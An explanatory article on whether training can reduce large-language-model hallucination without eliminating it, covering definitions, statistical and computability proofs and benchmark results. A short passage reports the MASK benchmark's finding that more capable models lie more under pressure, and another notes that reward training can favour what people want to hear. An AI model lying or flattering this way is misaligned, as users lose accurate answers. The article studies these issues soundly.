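# Whether training can reduce language-model hallucination without eliminating it

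## What hallucination, elimination and reduction mean

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a large language model presents as fact. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then continues whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, draft legal briefs and write software. Most of what the models write is fluent, even when it is wrong.

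Developers try to make hallucinations rarer by changing how they train models and by adding tools such as web search. Whether they can succeed depends partly on whether success means no false statements ever, none in ordinary use, or fewer than before.

### What the word covers

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where in 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the term also came to mean fluent statements that are false about the world. These uses can conflict. Suppose a user supplies a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives,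 and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is correct about the world, but it counts as a hallucination when judged against the passage.

Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to fix in advance which body of facts counts as the truth, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. An unknown claim does not automatically count as a hallucination. Under the broader definition, which includes unsupported statements, an invented detail that nobody can check is still a hallucination if the model presents it as fact.

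Some philosophers would drop the word "hallucination". Hicks, Humphries and Slater, quoted in an Illinois Tech library guide, argue that language models were never designed to represent the world, so the problem is not that they hallucinate or lie.

Even people who accept the word "hallucination" use it for faults with different causes and remedies. A model may, for instance, faithfully reproduce an error from its training text, such as a myth repeated on thousands of web pages. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, excludes such errors. It counts an answer from memory as a hallucination only when the answer is inconsistent with the training data. Its example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since hosted the 2024 games. The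 answer is out of date but matches what the model learned. The distinction is sound but hard to apply from outside, because a grader who sees only a wrong answer cannot tell whether the model copied it or made it up. Tests that simply compare answers with the truth therefore count both as hallucinations.

Lying is different from hallucination. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that departs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. A model's belief here is the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to answer otherwise. Ren and colleagues first ask about a fact in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer falsely, then ask about the same fact three times without that pressure, and compare the answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate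 beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A lying model has the true answer available and a hallucinating one usually does not, so a method that supplies more facts could reduce hallucination without reducing lying.

Liu and colleagues describe a news article reporting that a company missed analysts' revenue forecasts, and a model's summary saying that the company exceeded them. Researchers call this an *intrinsic* hallucination because it conflicts with the text the user supplied. An *extrinsic* hallucination is one that the supplied text can neither support nor refute, typically because the model is answering from memory. Anyone can check a summary against its article, but the evidence for a claim from memory may be in any source or may not exist. The argument over whether training can end hallucination is mostly about claims from memory.

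Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* recounts a 2023 incident that clearly fits the definition. A lawyer at a New York firm used ChatGPT to draft a brief in a personal injury suit, and the brief cited as precedent more than six cases that did not exist. A federal judge fined the firm $5,000.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The inconsistency suggests that the model invented the dates. A model repeating a bad source would probably give the same date each time, and under the test that Ren and colleagues use, a model whose answers are inconsistent has no belief to lie about.

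Suppose the model had replied, "I don't know the date; if I had to guess, 10 September." The guess is wrong, but the reply does not present it as fact, so it is an error and not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues also treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. Many tests do not make this distinction. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual method of evaluation for checking only whether an answer is correct, which counts a confident falsehood and a hedged one as the same error. The definition leaves a loophole, since a model that began every sentence with "perhaps" would never hallucinate but would be of little use. Liu and colleagues close part of it by treating a definite figure, such as "70% likely", as a claim that can be false.

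### How developers train a model

Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer collects a very large amount of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any text. Nothing in this procedure labels sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper for general readers, points out that spelling follows patterns a model can learn, while a pet's birthday follows no pattern. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), when the model lacks an answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking.

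A base model makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer writes or collects example questions with the answers it wants and trains the model further on these pairs. The examples teach the model how to respond as well as what to say. The model learns to say "I don't know" if the examples pair that reply with questions it cannot answer reliably, but it learns to ​answer confidently if every example has a confident answer.

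In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers instead of copying supplied ones. A person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. The score, called the reward, may come from software that checks a mathematical result or from a second model that has learned which of two replies people tend to prefer. The model learns to do more of whatever earns a high reward, but as *Deep Learning for Physicists* observes, what people want to hear is not always true. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up *post-training*.

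A *training lever* is anything in these stages that a developer can change to alter how often the model hallucinates: the pretraining text, the example answers or the rewards. Other measures leave the model unchanged and apply only when it is used. Web search adds retrieved pages to the model's input before it answers, and a human or automatic checker reads the answer before it is passed on. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) sorts the known remedies into prompt-based, retrieval-based, reasoning-based and "model-centric" groups. Remedies in the last group change the model itself through fine-tuning or a new architecture, and most training levers belong there.

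Measures applied only when a model is in use can have large effects. Halluhard is a benchmark of three-turn conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases on this benchmark without web search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. The model was the same both times, so training doesn't explain the difference. The distinction between training and use is not completely sharp, though, because a developer can also train a model to decide when to search.

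### Right, wrong or abstained

When a factual question has one correct answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or *abstain*, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 such questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its *accuracy*, the share of all questions it gets right, is 50%. Its *error rate*, the share of all questions it gets wrong, is 20%. Its *coverage*, the share of all questions it attempts, is 70%.

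The developer then trains three new versions and puts the same 100 questions to each. The figures are invented.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Trained on more facts | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Trained to abstain more | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Trained always to answer | 55 | 45 | 0 |

More facts and more abstention both halve the error rate. Ten users who would have received a false answer receive a true one if the model has more facts, or no answer if it abstains more. Bang and colleagues similarly note that abstention prevents hallucinated content but adds no factual knowledge. The version that always answers has higher accuracy than the original but gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

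*Reduction* means a lower rate of hallucination on a stated set of questions. The rate alone does not show how the developer lowered it. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Errors fell by 49 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2, with abstentions making up the difference. OpenAI counts every wrong answer here as a hallucination, which makes counting easier but ignores whether the model hedged its guess.

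### Three senses of elimination

*Elimination* means no hallucinations at all, but a claim of elimination is incomplete until it specifies which inputs it covers. In the strictest sense, the model never presents a false statement as fact in response to any possible input, however obscure or contrived. A more practical sense covers only the inputs the model receives in use. In a third sense, the model may abstain from some questions in a stated set, but every answer it attempts must be right.

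If an airline's chatbot receives only questions about baggage and answers them all correctly for as long as it is in service, it has eliminated hallucination on the inputs met in use. It might still invent a biography if asked about a medieval bishop, in which case it has not eliminated hallucination on all possible inputs, even if no passenger ever asks such a question. If it attempts ten of the 100 questions on a church history test and gets one wrong, it has not eliminated hallucination among the questions it chooses to answer either. Another model that attempts only five, gets them all right and abstains on the other 95 would meet this last standard on that test, but could still invent a baggage rule later.

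Results from released models show how much hallucination rates depend on the inputs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 Thinking with web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, which is close to the maximum possible given the errors in the test itself. The later GPT-5.2 Thinking, also with web search, hallucinated in 38.2% of cases on Halluhard.

A system that answers very few questions can easily eliminate hallucination in the strictest sense, which is never hallucinating on any input. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, it never hallucinates. Any argument that elimination is impossible, including the mathematical proofs, therefore needs an assumption about how much the model has to answer, or a rule that counts abstaining as a failure.

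### The dispute

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore call hallucination inherent to language models. They told Scientific American that every model is unable to learn some part of the real world and will inevitably hallucinate about that part. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said that it is impossible to guarantee that what a model generates is factual.

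Others say hallucination can be managed. Amr Awadallah, head of the AI company Vectara, proposes pairing a hallucination detector with an automatic editor that corrects errors before they reach the user. Dilek Hakkani-Tür of the University of Illinois wants to tie models to reliable sources such as medical literature. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which focuses on financial institutions, accepts that complete elimination is out of reach and aims to manage the risk. OpenAI goes further, arguing that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Raza Habib, a former Google researcher, told Fortune (2024) that a solution would arrive within a year and that models did not need one to be useful.

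Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in a CNBC interview that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating," as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026) dates the interview to 6 February 2026. In November 2024, Huang had said that a solution to hallucination was several years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*.

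## The statistical argument that pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model which predicts text well has to invent certain kinds of facts, at a rate that can be estimated from the training data. The result holds even if every sentence in the data is true. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived it from a more general result that also covers prompts and the reply "I don't know". The version that Nature published in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), keeps the claim that next-word pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination. This claim concerns base models, before any post-training.

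Predicting text well can lead to false statements when a developer uses the predictor to generate text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because reviewers called it divine. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor should give them a proportionate share of probability, and a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working properly. But a program that makes up such a sentence at random will almost always produce a false one.

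### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that looks easier than writing, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. In their test, called Is-It-Valid, half of the statements come from the true training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If |E| is the number of plausible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. A model that reproduced the training distribution exactly would write no errors and would classify almost perfectly. Where classification is hard, then, a model that fits its training text well must also write errors. The paper states the relation as:

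err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates any of the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often any of those statements occurs in its training text.

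The proof treats wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, while the statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which explains the factor of 2. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model gives low probability to some of the real text. The total probability the model gives to all low-probability statements is within δ of their share of the real text. Little of that probability can fall on true statements, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on false statements.

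For example, suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets half the test wrong, and doubling that gives 1. With one valid date, |V|/|E| is 1/364, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The inequality therefore gives a minimum error of 363/364, about 99.7%. The model's actual error is 364/365, which is almost the same.

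Nothing in the proof depends on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time.

### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

A model's overall error rate depends on how often the classification is hopeless. Kalai and Vempala separate *systematic* facts, which follow from rules, from *arbitrary* facts, which do not. That 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, so a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right even if nobody has written it down before. Birthdays are arbitrary. In the 2025 version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out this one. If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, any learning method can only guess.

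A developer cannot count the facts missing from a model's training data, but can estimate the *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next item will be of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method, which Good published in 1953, that estimates it from the items that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20/100, or 20%. Each of those 20 sightings was the first and only one of its species, which suggests that new species are still turning up at about that rate. Ecologists and builders of language models both estimate missing mass, and according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the bias of the Good-Turing estimate shrinks in proportion to the size of the sample.

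Kalai and Vempala apply the same estimate to facts. They call a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data a *monofact*. Kalai and colleagues count questions instead. Their *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. Replies of "I don't know" do not count as answers.

### The birthday example in numbers

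If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The percentage that appears once, the singleton rate, is a share of training examples, not of people. In a hypothetical data set of 100 million birthday statements, 20 million concern people whose birthday appears once, and the other 80 million concern 8 million people whose birthdays appear ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 71% of the people appear only once.

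The Good-Turing estimate implies that about one in five further birthday statements from the same source would be about someone whose birthday had not appeared before. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the source mentions them, the model has no information for one question in five. It guesses those birthdays correctly one time in 365, so its error rate is just under 20%.

These errors are about people who are absent from the data, so the 20% would remain even if the model had memorised all 28 million birthdays. The result does not imply that models get once-mentioned people wrong, because those people are used only to measure how many others are missing. A real model also fails to retain some facts that appear only once in its training data, which adds to the total.

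The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker than the rule of thumb. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is sr, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a floor of 18%. With only a million examples, the term in N grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed floor drops below 8%, though the best estimate is still about 20%.

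Kalai and colleagues show that no proof could raise the floor well above the singleton rate for arbitrary facts, because they describe a calibrated model whose error rate is very close to it. Their model memorises every answer it has seen and chooses at random among the possible answers to everything else. It also outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does for the same question. A calibrated model reproduces the text's rate of abstention, and people rarely admit ignorance in ordinary text, since someone who does not know a birthday usually doesn't write about it.

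### Whether the data has to be true

Both papers assume that the training data contains no errors. Every real data set contains some, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate, because a base model also copies some of the mistakes in its training data. The popular explanation that chatbots hallucinate because the internet contains so many false statements is therefore at best partial. If a developer removed every false sentence from the training text, the model would have no errors to copy, but it would still invent facts such as people's birthdays.

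Some of the other simplifications are less safe. Kalai and Vempala assume at most one fact per document, no prompt, and far more possible falsehoods than truths. They also assume *regularity*, which means that, given the training data, every claim outside it is equally likely to be true. They prove a weaker bound under a looser form of regularity, but concede that real-world complications might lower the minimum hallucination rate. For instance, documents that contain several related facts could make a model less likely to hallucinate. If a newspaper reports that a man turned 50 last Friday, his birthday can be calculated from the date of the report, so it is no longer quite arbitrary.

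The regularity assumption fails most clearly in science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that if the assumption held everywhere, a model could hardly ever state a new truth. Yet models have contributed to new mathematics, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The bound is therefore best applied only to names, dates and other details that nobody could work out.

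### Why prediction pushes towards calibration

The argument works only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a short reason why pretraining should make it small. For each piece of text, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is low when the model gives real text a high probability. Suppose that the statements a model rates above the threshold make up 70% of what it generates but only 60% of real text, so that δ is 0.1. Scaling the probabilities of those statements down a little, and the rest up to compensate, would reduce the average penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to this adjustment is exactly δ in size. As long as δ is not zero, the penalty can therefore be reduced by a simple adjustment, without the model learning any new facts. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end pretraining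 with δ close to zero.

Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that gave every possible string the same probability would have a δ of zero but would be useless. Roughly, pretraining rules out a model that is systematically overconfident or underconfident relative to the text.

Evidence from real models suggests that the calibration premise is sound for base models but doubtful for the assistants that people actually use. Both papers reprint OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which shows that the pretrained model's confidence closely matches how often it is right, and that the match is worse after reinforcement learning. But choosing among four letters differs from generating facts, and Kalai and Vempala admit that their own measure of calibration is intractable to compute for many models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides more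 relevant evidence from experiments on open-ended questions, which used sampling to measure confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact words. Base models were remarkably well calibrated without being trained for it. Reinforcement learning for instruction-following broke the calibration, and so did chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

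### Facts with a pattern and facts repeated often

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about systematic facts or facts that appear many times in its training data. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example. Invented references to articles and books are among the best-known hallucinations, even though real references should also appear many times, because authors list them on their websites and several indexes repeat them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited *capacity* as one cause. A model may have more adjustable numbers than there are articles in the world, but it also has to use them for everything else it learns.

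The general inequality, unlike the singleton rate, also covers errors of this sort. If no model of a given type can separate valid statements from errors, err_iiv stays high however much data the developer collects. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older kind that predicts each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern example is letter counting. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spells out the word and reliably counts one.

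Some errors persist even when the model has the relevant fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They also asked about the individual facts separately to check whether the model had them. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2.5% and 37% of answers were wrong when the model had to reply with only a name. Many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly. Hu and colleagues think that a frequent association in the training text outweighs the detail that matters. In their everyday example, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away recommend walking, because short distances usually go with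 walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

The singleton rate does not measure such cases, so they would remain even if a developer reduced it to zero.

### Whether the bound applies after post-training

Post-training may make δ large in a released model, in which case the inequality guarantees very little. Kalai and Vempala say their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They see it as a reason for post-training, which they say reduces hallucination but makes the model somewhat less calibrated. A model can also abstain, so Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to tests that grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

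Miscalibration (a large δ) removes the guarantee of errors, but it does not by itself reduce them. A model that confidently gives 1 January as the birthday of everyone it has never heard of is about as miscalibrated as a model can be. The lower bound on its error rate for those people therefore falls to roughly zero, but it is still wrong about 364 in 365 of them.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration can ever be enough to prevent hallucination. They kept the Kalai-Vempala assumptions about sparse and regular facts but dropped calibration, and considered only the *innovation rate*, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. In this framework, a model that never produces such statements cannot hallucinate, but any model that does almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. It can spread its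 probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably the wrong ones. If only one unseen statement in a million can be true, their bound implies, with 99% probability, that at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

More data does not stop such a model from producing false statements. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds grows weaker as the data set grows, which left open the possibility that a large enough data set would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the data set. They also tested the idea on very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the rate of new statements closely tracked the rate of bad ones. The judges in that test decided only whether a text could be a review, so the result is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

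Post-training must therefore move probability away from guesses about arbitrary facts, either towards facts the model has learned well or towards "I don't know". Das and Srivastava note that feedback on a model's outputs, which their framework leaves out, may reduce hallucination while the model continues to produce new statements.

### What a developer can change

The most obvious quantity to reduce is the missing mass. A developer can collect text about people and events that the data does not yet cover, leaving the model fewer facts to guess. This may not help much, however. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once, even as the data set grows, because each new batch adds new rare items.

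Copying a document that contains a once-mentioned birthday lowers the count of singletons, but it adds nobody else's birthday to the training data. The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent samples, so after copying, the count no longer measures how much is missing from the data. Repetition can still help a model retain a fact it has seen, and it can change the model's calibration.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments to separate these effects. They first trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on facts about films, such as actor, director and year. By varying how often facts occurred in the training data, they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because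 miscalibration also rose.

Miao and Kearns then held the monofact rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated older language models by fine-tuning them on 10,000 invented biographies and repeating a small part of the examples several times. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. They think the repetition concentrates the model's probability on facts it has learned firmly, so it generates uncertain ones less often.

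Repetition held back the model's accuracy at completing facts, which stayed about where it had been while an untreated model's accuracy kept improving. The timing also mattered, for reasons nobody has explained well. In two versions of GPT-2, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but late repetition increased it. Because these models are small and the biographies artificial, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect the theory predicts than for any particular training method. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

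Developers can also increase a model's capacity. A larger model can store more of the facts that appear only once in its training data, and a reasoning model can handle some patterns that earlier models could not. Neither improvement supplies an arbitrary fact that the data never contained.

Uzunoglu and colleagues found a reason not to minimize the singleton rate. They replaced the regularity assumption with a *frontier* of claims that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. A model that draws on the frontier makes, on average, one discovery per hallucination if each claim has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 90%.

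To test this, they fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to propose the chemical formulas of materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On materials held back from the same database, a higher share led to more correct new formulas and more false ones. Correct formulas also became more frequent on materials added to the database after the training data ended. When the researchers instead trained on the same examples three or five times in the second stage of training, calibration worsened as the share rose, and the extra discoveries disappeared. Losing them would not matter for a chatbot that answers questions about birthdays, because producing a new birthday is never a discovery.

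## The argument that no computable model can be free of hallucination

The singleton-rate bound applies only to calibrated base models, so it may not hold after post-training. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that for any language model a computer can run, there is a set of correct answers that the model fails to reproduce, whatever its architecture, training data, stage of training or prompts. Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

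### A world with one right answer to each question

Defining truth in the real world is difficult, so Xu and colleagues work in what they call a *formal world*. In it, a *ground-truth function*, f, gives a single correct output for every input, which can be any finite string of characters. In one of their examples, the input "Is shark a fish or mammal?" has the output "Fish." The function has to be computable, meaning that some program could produce the correct output for any input in a finite time.

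The language model is also a computable function. It takes in a string and returns a string, and the proof does not depend on how it does so. During training, the model receives correct pairs from the formal world for as long as the developer likes. In this proof, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f on at least one input. To be free of hallucination, it would have to match f on every input after some finite number of examples. This standard for elimination is stricter than ordinary usage because any mismatch counts as hallucination, even a harmless rewording.

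### The diagonal construction

Suppose there are only three models and three questions, each asking what number is in a closed box. Someone writes down all the models' answers before anything goes into the boxes.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 6 | 3 | **8** |
| Number put in the box | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The same person then fills the boxes by going down the diagonal, shown in bold, and adding one to each number. Model A answered 4 for box 1, so box 1 gets a 5. Model B answered 2 for box 2, so box 2 gets a 3. Model C answered 8 for box 3, so box 3 gets a 9. Every model is now wrong about at least one box. Model B happens to be right about the other two, but it had to be wrong about box 2 because the number placed there was one more than whatever it answered.

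Xu and colleagues construct f with an infinite table. The columns are all possible inputs, and the rows are all the models in some list that a program could write out, with a separate row for each stage of a model's training. The rows start with the first model untrained, the second model untrained, the first model after one example and the third model untrained, and they continue in an order that eventually reaches every combination of model and training stage. The models can be trained on f while it is still being constructed, because the model in any row has been trained only on examples whose answers are already fixed.

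A program can carry out the procedure by running each model and altering its answer, so f is computable, but no model on the list matches it.

A second theorem changes the rule to show that each model makes far more than one error. The number in box n must now differ from the answers that the first n models give for that box. The number in box 1 must differ from A's answer, the number in box 2 from A's and B's, and the number in box 3 from all three. Model A is then wrong about every box, B about every box from the second onwards, and C about every box from the third. There are infinitely many boxes, and each model is wrong about all but a finite number of them.

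The theorem needs a list because the same f has to make every model on it fail. According to Xu and colleagues, all existing language models answer within a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and a program can list every function of that kind. No program can list all computable functions, so for the general case they treat each model as a list of one, which means that different models may fail in different formal worlds. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, later proved that a single ground truth can make every computable model fail. That ground truth cannot be computable, because the program that computes it would then be a model that never fails.

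A model therefore cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work. The model and its checking procedure together form another computable function, which fails in some formal world. The same is true of a group of models that vote on an answer. Xu and colleagues say the theorem does not apply to systems that consult an outside source such as a database, because the source provides information about f that did not come from training examples.

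### Whether the real world is like this

In the real world, nobody decides what is true by looking at what models answer and choosing something else. Xu and colleagues reason that their result still applies because the formal world is part of the real one. That argument is weak by itself. We could also define a formal world in which 3 + 8 is 12, and a pocket calculator would fail there, but this is no reason to distrust calculators.

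Xu and colleagues also prove that, for any set of computable ground truths that a program can list, some model can learn each of them perfectly from a finite number of examples. So whether a model can avoid hallucination depends on which truths it has to learn.

Problems known to be hard provide better evidence about the real world. No program can determine, in every case, whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, so a model that had to reply "yes" or "no" every time would sometimes be wrong. Other problems can be solved, but take too long. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n made of the letters a and b, so a model with limited time cannot list them all when n is large.

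Xu and colleagues tested five models on this last task between December 2023 and May 2024. Meta's Llama 2 failed at strings of three letters. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo managed six letters but failed at seven, although each model had three attempts and needed only one success. The correct answer at seven letters is a list of 128 strings, or 896 characters, and GPT-4 Turbo could handle 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A very short program can produce that list, so the theorem cannot explain the failure. The models failed at a task that was computationally possible for them, and better models can correct errors of that kind.

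### Whether "I don't know" counts as a failure

Read literally, Xu and colleagues' definition counts abstention as hallucination. Each input has only one correct output, so "I don't know" is a hallucination unless f gives that reply. A model that always abstained would therefore hallucinate on almost every input.

They take the opposite view when discussing practical implications. A model may then refuse any number of questions, and a model that refuses them all does not hallucinate. They also accepted abstention in one of their experiments, in which models had to work out an ordering of strings from examples. When a test involved strings missing from the examples, a model passed if it replied "unknown" to every statement.

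If a model can abstain, only a weaker theorem holds: a model that answers even one question outside its training data is wrong in some formal world. Xu and colleagues give the example of ranking items such as films. A model learns how some items rank and must then rank two new ones, and the construction makes the true order the opposite of the model's answer. The training data contains nothing about the new items, so the model would do better to abstain, as it would if asked for a birthday it had never seen.

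Kalai and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues among those who call hallucination inevitable. As a counterexample, they offer the system mentioned earlier, which answers from a fixed table and a calculator and otherwise abstains. This system fails on nearly every input under the literal definition of hallucination, but never hallucinates under the ordinary one. Because its calculator answers sums that aren't in the table, the system is wrong in some formal world, but only one where arithmetic is different.

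The counterexample refutes the claim that every computable system must hallucinate. Undecidable problems in logic still support the claim that no computable system can answer every question correctly. The fixed table is a poor substitute for a chatbot because it declines to answer almost everything people ask. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many questions a system must answer to count as a useful language model.

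### How often the failing inputs occur

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely, even if it has to answer every question. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the tenth has infinitely many failures, but users encounter one only once in 1,024 questions on average. Xu and colleagues concede that their work gives little insight into probabilities, and they are optimistic that developers can make hallucination less severe in many applications.

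Suzuki and colleagues proved a formal version of this reply. They define the *hallucination probability* as the chance that a model's output is unacceptable when the input is drawn at random from those the model receives in use. Each input must have at least one acceptable output and may have several. They show that a certain training method can bring this probability below any chosen level, given enough data of sufficient quality. The result holds for every possible ground truth, including those that the diagonal construction produces.

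The Rote Memorizer method stores every question in the training data with its answer. It returns the stored answer when it receives one of these questions, and an empty string otherwise. Common questions are likely to appear in a large enough data set, and the questions missing from it are so rare that they add little to the probability of hallucination.

The training data has to meet strict conditions. Every answer in it must be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say the argument still works as long as the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the questions users ask. To calculate in advance how much data is enough, the developer must also know roughly how long users' inputs are.

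The amount of training data required grows exponentially with the length of the input. If inputs contain only the 26 letters and spaces, and 99.5% of them are no more than 20 characters long, then by the formula in the proof it takes more than 10³⁴ examples to get the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence. Language models typically train on trillions of tokens, or around 10¹³. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the exponential growth unless it makes assumptions about the structure of language or of the truth. They stress that practical models do not need so much data, because natural language has structure that a model can exploit.

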